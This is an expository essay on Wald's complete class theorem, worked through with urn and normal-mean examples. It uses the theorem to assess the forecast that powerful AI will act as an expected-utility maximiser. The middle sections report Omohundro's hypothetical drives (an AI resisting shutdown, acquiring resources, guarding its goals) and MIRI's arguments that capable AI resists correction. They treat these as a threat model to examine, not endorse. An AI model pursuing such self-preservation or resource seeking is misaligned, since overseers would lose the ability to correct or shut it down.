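# When undominated decision rules are not Bayesian, and what this means for predictions about powerful AI

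## What does a complete class theorem say?

A complete class theorem is a result in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that studies how to use data to choose among actions. It links two standards for a plan of action. A plan meets the first standard if no other plan does at least as well however the world turns out and better in at least one case. It meets the second if it has the lowest average loss under some set of probabilities for the ways the world might turn out, so that a Bayesian with those probabilities could choose it. Under conditions that vary from theorem to theorem, every plan that meets the first standard also meets the second. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first results of this kind in the 1940s.

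The link has interested people outside statistics because the first standard contains no probabilities about which world is the true one. Defenders of Bayesian reasoning cite it in support of their view, arguing that an agent that holds no opinion in advance will still act as though it held one if it never passes up an improvement that has no downside. Some writers on AI go further and predict on this basis that very capable AI systems will act as Bayesians. Both uses depend on the theorem's conditions, and the effect of those conditions is easiest to see in the simplest case, where everything is finite.

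### The ingredients, with two urns

*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, has an example small enough to work by hand. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws one ball from one of the urns and shows it to an agent, who must name the urn. The agent's loss is 10 if it names urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, 6 if it makes the opposite mistake, and 0 if it is right.

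A *state* is one way the world might be. Here there are two states, one for each urn. Statisticians call a state a parameter and the set of all states the parameter space. The colour of the ball is the *observation*, the urn the agent names is the *action*, and the cost is the *loss*. A *rule* is a plan that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible observation. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its expected loss when that state is the true one, so a rule has one risk for each state.

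Take the rule "answer urn 1 on green, otherwise urn 2". If the ball came from urn 1, the agent errs on red and blue, which turn up 30% of the time, and the risk is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it came from urn 2, the agent errs on green, 20% of the time, and the risk is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. With two possible answers to each of three colours there are eight rules that use no lottery:

| Colours on which the agent answers "urn 1" | Risk if urn 1 is true | Risk if urn 2 is true | A rule that dominates it |
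|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 | – |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | – |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | green |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | green |
| red, blue | 7 | 4.8 | green |
| red, green | 2 | 3.6 | blue, green |
| blue, green | 1 | 3.6 | – |
| all | 0 | 6 | – |

One rule *dominates* another when it has no higher risk in any state and lower risk in at least one. A rule is *admissible*, or undominated, if no available rule dominates it. Admissibility is a weak requirement. Four of the eight rules meet it, including two that ignore the ball. Always answering "urn 1", for example, is admissible because no other rule has zero risk when urn 1 is the true urn.

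A *prior* is a probability distribution over states that the agent holds before seeing the data. If λ is the prior probability of urn 1, a rule's average risk is λ times its risk under urn 1 plus (1 − λ) times its risk under urn 2. A rule is *Bayes* if it minimizes this average for some prior. At λ = 1/2, the best rule is "urn 1 on green", with an average risk of 2.1. The best rule changes three times as λ rises from 0 to 1. Below about 0.15, the agent should always answer urn 2. Between about 0.15 and 6/11, it should answer urn 1 only on green. Between 6/11 and about 0.71, it should answer urn 1 on blue or green, and above about 0.71 it should always answer urn 1. These are the same four rules that no other rule dominates.

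The set-up assumes probabilities for drawing each colour from each urn. Abram Demski shows in *Complete Class* (2018) that this assumption is easy to remove. Suppose a thermometer sometimes reads one degree when the temperature is zero. We can treat this as two states, one in which the reading is right and one in which it is wrong, instead of a single state with a noisy reading. Every observation then has probability zero or one in each state, and the only remaining uncertainty is about which state is true.

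### The finite theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may randomize. Then every rule that is not Bayes for any prior is dominated by a Bayes rule, so every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. Statisticians call a set of rules a *complete class* when every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it, so the Bayes rules form a complete class. Someone choosing a rule therefore loses nothing by considering only Bayes rules.

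The proof is geometric and follows the one given in full in *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026). Each rule can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its risks, one for each state. In the urn problem, "urn 1 on green" is the point (3, 1.2). The risk set contains the points for all rules, including randomized ones.

Mixing gives this set its shape. Take two rules d and d′, and let the agent follow d with probability q and d′ otherwise. In every state θ,

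R(θ, mixture) = q · R(θ, d) + (1 − q) · R(θ, d′).

The risk point of the mixture therefore lies on the segment between the other two, and the agent can reach every point on that segment by varying q. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In the urn problem, the risk set is the smallest convex polygon containing the eight points in the table. With k actions and m possible observations, there are kᵐ rules without lotteries, and the risk set is the smallest convex solid containing their risk points, including its boundary.

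Now let r* be the risk point of an admissible rule. Let S be the risk set together with every point that is at least as bad in every state as some point in the risk set. S is still convex. The point r* must lie on the boundary of S. If it lay inside, we could lower all its coordinates by some small amount ε and remain in S. Some rule would then have a risk at least ε lower in every state, so it would dominate the admissible rule.

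A standard theorem of convex geometry supplies the next step. At any boundary point of a closed convex set there is a plane (in two dimensions, a line) that touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. In symbols, there are weights π₁, …, πₖ, not all zero, such that

π₁r₁ + … + πₖrₖ ≥ π₁r*₁ + … + πₖr*ₖ for every point r in S.

None of the weights can be negative. If we raise the j-th coordinate of r* by t > 0 and leave the others unchanged, the new point is worse than r*, so it belongs to S, and the inequality reduces to t·πⱼ ≥ 0. We then divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to one and form a prior. By the inequality, no rule has a lower average risk under this prior than the rule at r*, so that rule is Bayes.

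The second half of the theorem follows from the first. Let d be a rule that is not Bayes. Among all rules with no higher risk than d in any state, choose a rule e whose risks have the smallest sum. Such a rule exists because the risk set is bounded and includes its edges. No rule dominates e, because that rule would also have no higher risk than d in any state, and its risks would have a smaller sum. So e is admissible, and by the first half it is Bayes. If e had the same risk as d in every state, d would be Bayes too. So e has lower risk than d in at least one state, and therefore dominates d.

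This argument assumes nothing about beliefs. The prior comes out at the end, as the tilt of a plane, and the rule may not determine it. At the corner (3, 1.2), many lines of different slope touch the polygon, one for each λ between about 0.15 and 6/11. An observer who saw an agent follow "urn 1 on green" could therefore conclude only that the agent's prior, if it had one, was in that range. Along an edge, only one slope is possible. The lecture notes give the example of a rule that answers urn 1 on green, urn 2 on red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 on blue. Its risk is 24/11, or about 2.18, whichever urn is true. It lies on the edge between (3, 1.2) and (1, 3.6), and is Bayes only for λ = 6/11. An agent with that prior would be indifferent about what to answer on blue, so randomizing would be optimal but not required.

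Polson and Zantedeschi also have an example in which a natural rule loses to a Bayesian one. A forecaster watches n tosses of a coin of unknown bias and announces a probability of heads for the next toss. The penalty is the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Announcing the observed frequency of heads looks hard to fault. But if all the tosses so far were heads, the forecaster gives tails a probability of zero, and tails then costs an infinite amount. Unless the coin has two heads or two tails this can always happen, so the risk is infinite at every bias. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count, which is what a Bayesian with one particular prior would do, keeps the risk finite at every bias and so dominates. After ten heads in ten tosses that forecaster announces 10.5/11, or about 95%. (Infinite risks lie outside the plane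 argument above, which needs finite coordinates, but here one can compare the two rules directly.)

### What the coin flip does

The whole theorem depends on the step about mixing. Demski's essay has the clearest illustration. There are two possible worlds and no observations, and higher payoffs are better. One option has payoffs (2, 2), meaning 2 in either world. A second has payoffs (1, 10), and a third has (10, 1).

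No Bayesian would take the safe option. If p is the probability of the first world, the other two options have expected payoffs of 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. These always add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more, while the safe option pays 2. Yet neither option dominates (2, 2), since each pays only 1 in one of the worlds. So when only these three options are available, (2, 2) is undominated but is not Bayes for any prior, and the theorem fails.

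It holds again once the agent may toss a coin. A fair toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world, which beats the safe option's 2. Any lottery between the two that gives (10, 1) a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates the safe option. In the picture, the three options are isolated points, and (2, 2) lies in the hollow between the other two. Mixing fills in the segment from (1, 10) to (10, 1), which passes well above (2, 2), so there is no longer a hollow where an undominated option could lie.

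So the theorem rules out (2, 2) by adding lotteries to the menu. It also assumes that a lottery is worth its average before the coin lands, although the agent who tosses will end up with 10 in one world or 1 in the other. The geometric argument assumes, without showing, that real agents randomize and that they should value lotteries this way.

### From Bayes back to undominated

The converse, that Bayes rules are admissible, needs a separate proof and a condition on the prior. A prior has *full support* if it gives every state positive probability; *Complete Class* calls such priors "non-dogmatic". In the finite case, every Bayes rule for a full-support prior is admissible. If another rule dominated it, that rule would have no higher risk in any state and lower risk in at least one. Since every state has positive probability, the dominating rule's average risk under the prior would be strictly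 lower. This is impossible, because a Bayes rule minimizes that average.

The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero weight. Suppose we replace one green ball in urn 2 with a yellow one. Urn 1 has no yellow balls, so a yellow ball must have come from urn 2. For an agent who is certain from the start that the ball comes from urn 1, always answering "urn 1" is a Bayes rule, with an average risk of zero. So is answering "urn 2" on yellow and "urn 1" otherwise, because the agent expects never to see yellow. The first rule has risks (0, 6) and the second has risks (0, 5.94). The second dominates the first, but the agent is indifferent between them.

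The lecture notes mention in passing that not every Bayes rule is admissible. *Complete Class* is less careful and states the finite theorem as an equivalence, saying that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the rule in the yellow-ball case is Bayes-optimal for some prior but not admissible. In the finite setting, the equivalence is correct if "some prior" means some full-support prior.

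A rule is Bayes for some prior exactly when it is *extended admissible*, meaning that no other rule beats it by a fixed amount ε > 0 in every state at once. This equivalence needs no condition on the prior. The proof above shows that every extended admissible rule is Bayes, because it needed only this property to place r* on the boundary. Conversely, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) note in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, every Bayes rule is extended admissible, since a rule that was better by ε in every state would be better by ε on average under any prior. Full admissibility is a little stricter. Always answering "urn 1" passes only the weaker test, because its rival gains nothing when urn 1 is true.

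### A risk set with a curved edge

Under the theorem, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior, but that prior may assign zero probability to some states. In the urn problem, every admissible rule is also Bayes for a prior without zeros. For example, always answering "urn 1" is Bayes for an agent who is certain of urn 1, and also for every agent whose λ is above 0.71. This is because the risk set is a polygon, and a supporting line at a corner can be tilted and still support the set at that corner.

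When the risk set is curved, an admissible rule may be Bayes only for a prior that gives some state zero probability. Suppose there are two states and no data, and the agent picks any point in a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1). Its loss is the first coordinate if the first state is true and the second coordinate if the second is. The admissible points form the quarter of the circle that faces the origin, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The end point (0, 1) is admissible because no other point of the disc has a first coordinate as low as 0. The tangent to the disc there is vertical, which corresponds to a prior with weight 1 on the first state and 0 on the second. An agent that gives the second state any weight at all does better at another point. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the best point is about (0.006, 0.890), and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about (0.00005, 0.990). The best point approaches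 (0, 1) as the second state's probability shrinks, but reaches it only when that probability is 0.

No open-minded Bayesian would make this choice, yet it is undominated. The theorem still holds, because the choice is Bayes for some prior. But that prior gives zero probability to a state that the problem lists as possible, and the same kind of prior allowed a dominated rule to count as Bayes in the yellow-ball case. So even with only two states, the undominated rules are not exactly the rules that sensible Bayesians would use.

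The same difficulty arises in welfare economics, where people take the place of states. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and economists ask whether every such outcome maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) collects the known results. Maximizing a sum with strictly positive weights always gives a Pareto optimum, but some Pareto optima, such as (0, 1) on the disc, maximize no such sum. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that these exceptions are limits of outcomes that do maximize sums with strictly positive weights, as the calculation on the disc suggests.

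Every such limit is undominated when there are two people or two states, but not always when there are three. Che and colleagues draw a tilted cone, adapted from the 1953 paper, on which a sequence of points, each optimal for some positive weights, converges to a point that the tip of the cone dominates. For decision rules, this means that a limit of Bayes rules for full-support priors can be dominated even with three states.

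When the risk set has finitely many corners and flat sides, neither problem arises. Luan (2017), in *Efficient Solutions in Generalized Linear Vector Optimization*, credits Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell with the result that the undominated set is then a union of finitely many faces. In the urn problem it consists of three edges joined end to end. Che and colleagues show that strictly positive weights then suffice for every undominated point. One way to see why is to ask how far one could lower the sum of the risks from a given point without raising any of them. With flat sides this is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and at an undominated point the answer is zero. Every solvable linear program has a matching set of multipliers, one for each constraint. Here the multiplier for each risk must be at least 1, because each unit of risk removed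 counts for one unit in the sum. Rescaled to sum to 1, these multipliers form a supporting prior with no zero entries.

A problem with finitely many observations and actions always has a risk set of this sort, so a rule for that problem is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some full-support prior. If the actions or observations range over a continuum, the risk set can have a curved boundary, even with only two states.

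Che and colleagues also found an exact description that covers the curved case. It applies several sets of weights in sequence. The first set, which may contain zeros, is used to maximize, the second breaks any remaining ties, and so on, until a last set whose weights are all strictly positive. An outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some such sequence, and the sequence never needs more rounds than there are people. In the yellow ball example, an agent certain of urn 1 would break its ties by asking what to do if the ball came from urn 2 after all, and would answer "urn 2" on yellow.

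### Wald's compact case

Most statistical problems have infinitely many states. The bias of a coin, for example, can be any number from 0 to 1, so a rule has a curve of risks, one for each possible bias, instead of a short list. Wald showed that the theorem still holds if the problem is compact and the risks are continuous.

When states can be described by finitely many numbers, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and includes its edges. The biases from 0 to 1 inclusive are compact. The number line is not compact because it is unbounded, and neither are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which lack their end points. In a compact set, any infinite sequence of points accumulates around some point in the set, so a sequence of ever better choices cannot grow without limit or approach only a point outside the set. Duanmu and Roy give a simple example of what can go wrong without compactness.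 There is one state, the agent picks any number greater than 0 and up to 1, and that number is the loss. Halving any choice lowers the loss, so every rule is dominated, and none is admissible or Bayes. If 0 is added to the menu, choosing it is both admissible and Bayes.

*Continuity* of risk means that a small change in the state makes only a small change in the risk. This assumption excludes some familiar problems. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) gives the example of testing whether the mean of a bell-shaped distribution is exactly zero, with a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The loss for a verdict of "zero" jumps from 0 to 1 when the true mean changes from zero to 0.0001.

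Under both conditions, the proof has the same structure as in the finite case. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives this proof for a compact set of states. Each rule is now a point in a space of continuous functions, and a plane still separates an admissible rule from everything better. The weights on a finite list of states become a linear operation on continuous functions that never turns a positive function into a negative number. By the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, every such operation on a compact space amounts to averaging against a measure, which is a way of spreading weight over the states. Rescaling the measure to a total of one gives a prior.

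Versions of the theorem differ in their hypotheses. In one that Duanmu and Roy quote, the Bayes rules form a complete class if the sets of states and actions are compact subsets of finite-dimensional Euclidean space, the probability density of the data is continuous in both the data and the state, the loss is continuous in the action, and every rule has a continuous risk. Their own theorem, which has fewer conditions, says that if the set of states is compact and all risks are continuous, a rule is Bayes if and only if it is extended admissible. The finite proof gave the same equivalence.

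The converse for full-support priors also holds if risks are continuous. On a continuous range, full support means positive weight on every region, however small. It can't require positive weight on every single state, because a prior spread evenly over the biases from 0 to 1 gives each exact bias a probability of zero. Without continuity, the converse can fail. Suppose two actions have zero loss at every bias, except that the first has a loss of 1 if the bias is exactly one half. The second dominates the first, but their average losses under the even prior are equal, so the dominated action is Bayes. Continuity excludes this case because, as Polson and Zantedeschi explain, a rule that is strictly better at one state is then also strictly better throughout some small region around it. A full-support prior gives that region positive weight, so a dominating rule has a strictly lower average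 risk.

People can reasonably differ on how much of practice the compact case covers. Wald pointed out that the set of all normal distributions with a standard deviation of one and any mean is not compact, and neither are most textbook families whose unknowns have no limits. He thought the restriction was tolerable in applied work, where people can often name bounds that the unknown will not exceed. He still wanted to remove it, and most of the 1949 paper consists of theorems with weaker conditions. When the unknown can be any real number, an undominated rule need not be Bayes for any prior.

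## How is the theorem used to predict what powerful AI will be like?

The forecast that powerful AI will act as a Bayesian started from an argument about wasted resources. About ten years later, writers on AI brought in Wald's complete class theorem as firmer support for much the same conclusion. How much the theorem's exceptions can weaken the forecast therefore depends on how much the forecast relies on the theorem.

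### Vulnerabilities and self-improvement

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives an early version of this argument. Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could improve itself, and he wanted to know what such a system would become. Economists already had a theory of rational agents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage and others, had listed axioms for sensible choice and proved that any agent obeying them maximizes *expected utility*. Such an agent acts as if it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

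Omohundro saw that this establishes little about machines, since an AI with a complicated history might not satisfy the axioms. He thought it a stronger argument to show that an agent that violates them has *vulnerabilities*, meaning ways of using up its resources with no benefit by its own standards. A driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. When outcomes are uncertain, a bookmaker can offer an inconsistent agent a set of bets, each of which it accepts, that together lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Omohundro claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

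Omohundro also needed a reason to think that the vulnerabilities would go away. He gave the example of a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours a day, for a month. Evolution had never removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He argued that a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for such flaws before they harmed it. It would therefore end up close to the economists' rational agent, whether it began as a neural network or a theorem prover. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, qualifies this by saying that the system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) likewise refers to approximating the best behaviour for a given level of resources.

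A robot that maximizes the number of chess games it wins will try to stay on, because it can't win games once somebody turns it off. More matter and energy would help it win more games, so it will try to get them. It will also guard its utility function, because a future self with other goals would win fewer games. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the 2007 talk, Omohundro limited them to agents whose goals more resources would serve. He thought designers could try to build limits on resource use into the goals, though he expected the pressure to acquire resources to remain.

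### A price for a life

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made dominance central to the argument. In his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No set of relative values for the two fruits is consistent with all three trades, and Yudkowsky claims more generally that this kind of inconsistency always involves a dominated strategy.

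His hospital example comes closest to the geometry of Wald's theorem. An administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he succeeds, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, such that Robert bought every option that cost less and none that cost more. Robert need not have any price in mind. If he bought every option below $500,000 a life and none above $600,000, and there were no options in between, any price in that range fits his choices. The prior in the urn problem was inferred from choices in the same way, as a range of weights.

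The example also needs something like the coin flip. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and can save 15 lives for $5 million or 8 lives for $4 million. He can afford only the second option, at $500,000 a life, even though the first costs about $333,000 a life, so no single price per life fits his choice. If he could buy four-fifths of the first option, he would save 12 lives and a single price would fit again. Yudkowsky notes the problem and restricts the claim to options that are small enough. In Wald's theorem, lotteries serve the same purpose as small options.

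For choice under uncertainty, the essay gives a demonstration rather than a proof. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that, if it goes badly, leaves the person with nothing. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million one and, if the toss goes well, another penny to switch back, ending up with the original option and two cents less. But an agent that foresaw the second payment could refuse to make the first, so the demonstration works only on agents that don't plan ahead. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues more generally that agents can reject the axiom these preferences violate without becoming exploitable.

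Yudkowsky did not present any of this as proof. As far as he understood, the "real argument" was Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. In his paraphrase, any rule either corresponds to Bayesian updating on some prior or "is strictly dominated by some Bayesian strategy". This matches the finite version of the theorem, but he left out the restriction to finite cases.

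His forecast is more guarded than Omohundro's. He expects a real AI to fall short of perfect consistency, which would take too much computation. But a very advanced AI's mistakes may be too subtle for people to spot, and then it will look to them, at least approximately, as if it had probabilities and a utility function. In the essay, he doesn't say which utility function that would be or derive a drive for resources or self-protection.

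### Offering a better rule

*Complete Class*, Demski's 2018 essay, contains the fullest case for preferring Wald's theorem to the older arguments. Demski wanted to find out which assumptions of decision theory are weakest and what happens without them, not to forecast AI. He was also interested in teaching people to reason better. He wanted an argument for Bayesian decision theory to show directly why the theory matters for results.

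He found that Dutch book arguments fail that test. They treat a belief as a willingness to bet, but an agent can hold a belief and decline the bet. Money pump arguments, which are based on circular preferences, assume that the agent does not notice it is going in circles, or at least that the cost of doing so cannot influence its choice. Both kinds of argument show that the agent would lose in hypothetical games, but it is unclear why an agent that will never play those games should change how it makes its actual decisions.

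Criticism based on a complete class theorem identifies a better rule than the agent's for the problem it actually faces. Suppose an agent in the urn problem answers "urn 1" on red and green. An adviser can tell it to answer "urn 1" on blue instead of red, which helps if urn 1 is the true urn and does no harm if urn 2 is. The agent has no reason to refuse, whatever it believes about the urns. The argument doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent, and Demski describes the model as "helping the irrational agent".

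Wald's theorem seems clearly better than the threat of exploitation as a justification, but it is weaker in one respect as a basis for a forecast, because it doesn't identify anything that would make the agent change. In Omohundro's argument, adversaries look for irrationalities and take the agent's money, which gives it a reason to change or puts it out of business. A better rule that nobody has found has neither effect, so a forecaster who relies on Wald's theorem still has to explain how the AI, or the process that trains it, will find the improvement.

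Demski treated only finite problems and warned that this was "not a minor theoretical convenience". He wrote that with unbounded sets, matters get significantly more complicated and the justification for Bayesianism in particular is weaker.

### The forecast in four premises

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring a "surprisingly simple argument" that artificial general intelligence will behave as if maximizing expected utility. With the complete class theorem as its mathematical step, and with Omohundro's drives added at the end, the argument has four premises:

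1. A powerful AI will not follow a dominated policy.
2. Every undominated policy is Bayes.
3. An AI with a Bayes policy is a goal-directed maximizer, which steers towards some outcome across a wide range of situations.
4. Maximizers of this kind tend to seek resources and to resist correction.

If all four premises hold, powerful AI will tend to seek resources and resist correction. The converse claim, that Bayes policies are undominated, is not one of the premises, and the prediction does not need it.

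Premise 1 is a claim about machines, so the evidence for it has to come from machines. One can offer AIs choices in which one course of action dominates another and see whether more capable systems choose the dominated one less often. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists related tests on language models, which find high but imperfect consistency in some settings and failures to apply Bayes's theorem in others. Evidence about the mechanism that is supposed to make the premise true also matters. Omohundro relied on self-improvement, but Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs able to improve themselves would avoid it for fear of what a more capable system would do. Omohundro recognized that an agent could ruin its whole future, by its present standards, through a small mistake in rewriting its goals, but he concluded that it would proceed with great care. Salib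 argues that whether an AI would proceed depends on the order in which it gains abilities, because it might be able to improve itself before it can recognize the risk, or might already have learned how to do so safely.

Premise 2 is a theorem, so experiments on AI systems cannot refute it, but they can show that its conditions do not hold. The conditions to check are whether the AI faces a bounded set of possibilities, can randomize, and has a fixed loss to begin with. On the last condition, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, objects that the complete class theorem assumes a utility function from the start. The failures in unbounded and infinite problems directly affect only this premise.

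A better test of premise 3 would fit a utility function to some of an AI's choices and use it to predict others in new situations. Fitting the AI's past choices is not enough because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behavior fits some utility function. Premise 4 calls for mathematical study of which goals reward gathering resources, and for trials in which an AI has a real opportunity to gather them or to prevent its own shutdown.

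### What an agent should do and what an AI will do

The claim that an agent ought to be Bayesian is easy to confuse with the prediction that an AI will be. Demski defends the first in his essay. Yudkowsky ends his by asking both what framework he should use for his own decisions and what an advanced machine would look like from outside, and he gives the same answer to each.

The normative claim could be true even if the prediction is false. People who choose inconsistently between gambles may be making a mistake, but they keep making it. Omohundro called the economists' rational agent a poor model of human beings, and thought it a good model of AI only because of his account of self-improvement. The prediction could also come true even if the normative argument fails. *Revealed Rationality* reports work by Qiu and colleagues in which language models became much better at applying Bayes's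 theorem after training on the predictions of a Bayesian model. Developers who want that behaviour can train for it, regardless of what Wald's theorem implies about unbounded problems. A gap in the theorem therefore weakens the normative case directly, but weakens the prediction only to the extent that the theorem was the reason for believing it.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecast is in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its central claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. An online supplement, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, defends what amounts to premise 4. It argues that an AI that accepts correction must suspend core parts of its problem-solving whenever its programmers step in,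 and that such exceptions are fragile. It adds that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have struggled to define acceptance of correction even in toy models. These arguments start from an AI that is already good at pursuing goals, so they do not depend on premises 1 and 2.

Not everyone reads MIRI's position that way. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a September 2025 post about the source of MIRI's confidence, a critic says that the institute mistook its own model, coherence and expected utility, for reality. The critic asks whether anybody would predict that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, would try to hack the company to avoid retirement. That is a fair challenge to anyone who applies premises 3 and 4 to language models of that generation, but a weaker one to forecasts about much more powerful systems. A participant in another exchange, *Are there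 other better theories of rational agents?*, attributes the prediction of extinction to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem plus "a bucket of other premises", which seems a reasonable description of premises 1, 3 and 4.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, also from April 2026, examines the converse claim, that maximizing expected utility rules out dominated choices. Savage's axioms allow a prior over infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that gives each state probability zero although together they have probability one. If an option is improved by 1/n units of utility in each state n, the new option is better in every state, but its expected utility is the same. This is because, for any n, the first n states together have probability zero, and the gain in every later state is less than 1/n. An agent can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms and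 be indifferent between the two options. The post supports the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2023 argument that the theorems cited in this debate do not deliver protection from exploitation. This particular result does not affect the four-premise forecast, which never uses the converse, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that maximizing expected utility will by itself keep an AI from dominated choices.

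*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* replaces premise 1. It considers an agent whose choice depends only on the list of lotteries in front of it, and who must appoint a successor before knowing which choice the successor will face. The agent is *reflectively stable* if, whenever it can, it appoints a successor that would bring about the same results as it would itself. The theorem is that only expected utility maximizers are reflectively stable. For example, an agent that prefers expected values as close to 12 as possible would pick 10 over 16. But suppose its successor is equally likely to face that choice or one in which every option is worth 8. A successor that picks 10 would yield 9 on average, while one that picks 16 would yield 12, so the agent appoints the second, even though it would pick 10 itself.

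This argument needs no exploiter and no notion of dominance, but each lottery already specifies the probabilities, so the argument can be used to derive a utility function but not a prior. The forecast still depends on Wald's theorem for the claim that an agent with no opinion about the state of the world will act as though it had one.

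## Why can an undominated rule fail to be Bayes when the unknown is unbounded?

Premise 2 of the forecast, that every undominated policy is Bayes, fails in one of the simplest problems in statistics. An instrument gives one reading X of an unknown quantity θ, which may be any real number. The reading has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The agent must estimate θ, and its loss is its squared error. The obvious rule is to report the reading. The risk of this rule is the variance of the reading, which is 1 for every θ. No other rule dominates it, yet it is not Bayes for any proper prior.

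### No proper prior leads to the obvious estimate

Suppose the agent's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance v. Under squared error, the best estimate is the mean of the *posterior*, the agent's distribution for θ after seeing the data. Here that mean is vX/(1 + v), which is closer to zero than the reading X because error probably accounts for part of the size of a reading far from zero.

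With v = 99, the best rule reports 0.99X. Its risk in state θ is 0.9801 + 0.0001θ², which is the variance of 0.99X plus the square of its bias. The average of θ² under the prior is 99, so the average risk is 0.99, compared with 1 for reporting X. For any v, the lowest average risk is v/(1 + v), which is below 1. But 0.99X does not dominate X, because its risk exceeds 1 when θ is more than about 14 from zero, and at θ = 100 it is almost 2.

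This covers only normal priors. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown’s Work on Admissibility*, gives a formula that settles the matter for all the others. Let g(x) be the density that the agent's prior implies for the reading, and g′(x) its slope. The posterior mean is then

x + g′(x)/g(x).

If this equals x at every reading, the slope of g is zero everywhere, so g is constant. A constant density over the whole line has an infinite total, but a proper prior gives X a density that totals 1. So no proper prior makes "report the reading" the best rule.

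### Blyth's method

No rule beats X by a fixed margin ε in every state. Such a rule would have an average risk of at most 1 − ε under every prior, and no rule does that well under a normal prior with v = 1/ε. So reporting X is at least extended admissible.

Admissibility is harder to prove, because a dominating rule might be only slightly better, and only for a small range of θ. Blyth (1951), in *On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility*, introduced the method that statisticians now use. As the prior spreads out, the method compares the least a dominating rule would have to gain on average with the most any rule could gain.

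When v = 900, the prior's density near zero is about 0.0133, so the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 has a probability of about 0.0133. If some rule had a risk of at most 0.9 on this interval and at most 1 elsewhere, its average risk would be at least 0.00133 lower than X's. But the lowest average risk that any rule achieves under this prior is 900/901, which is only 0.00111 below 1, so no such rule exists.

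A smaller improvement, or one on a narrower interval, needs a larger v, but a large enough v always produces the contradiction. As v grows, the density near zero falls in proportion to 1/√v, and so does the gain that a dominating rule would have to achieve. The largest possible gain, 1/(1 + v), falls faster. Blyth's method multiplies each prior by √v to keep its density near zero at about 0.4. The excess risk of X over the best rule is then √v/(1 + v), which is 0.099 for v = 100, 0.010 for v = 10,000 and 0.001 for v = 1,000,000, and goes to zero as v grows.

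Now suppose a rule dominates X. It has lower risk in some state, and because risks in this problem are continuous, it has lower risk by at least some amount δ on an interval of some length L around that state. Its rescaled gain is then at least about 0.4 × δ × L for every large v. The rescaled gain can't exceed √v/(1 + v), which eventually drops below that number. So nothing dominates X. (With three or more unknown means the prior's density near zero falls too fast for this argument, and the conclusion itself is false.)

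James and Stein credit Hodges and Lehmann with a proof for the normal mean and Blyth with more general results. Blyth's loss could include the cost of taking observations, together with any function of the error that never decreases as the error grows.

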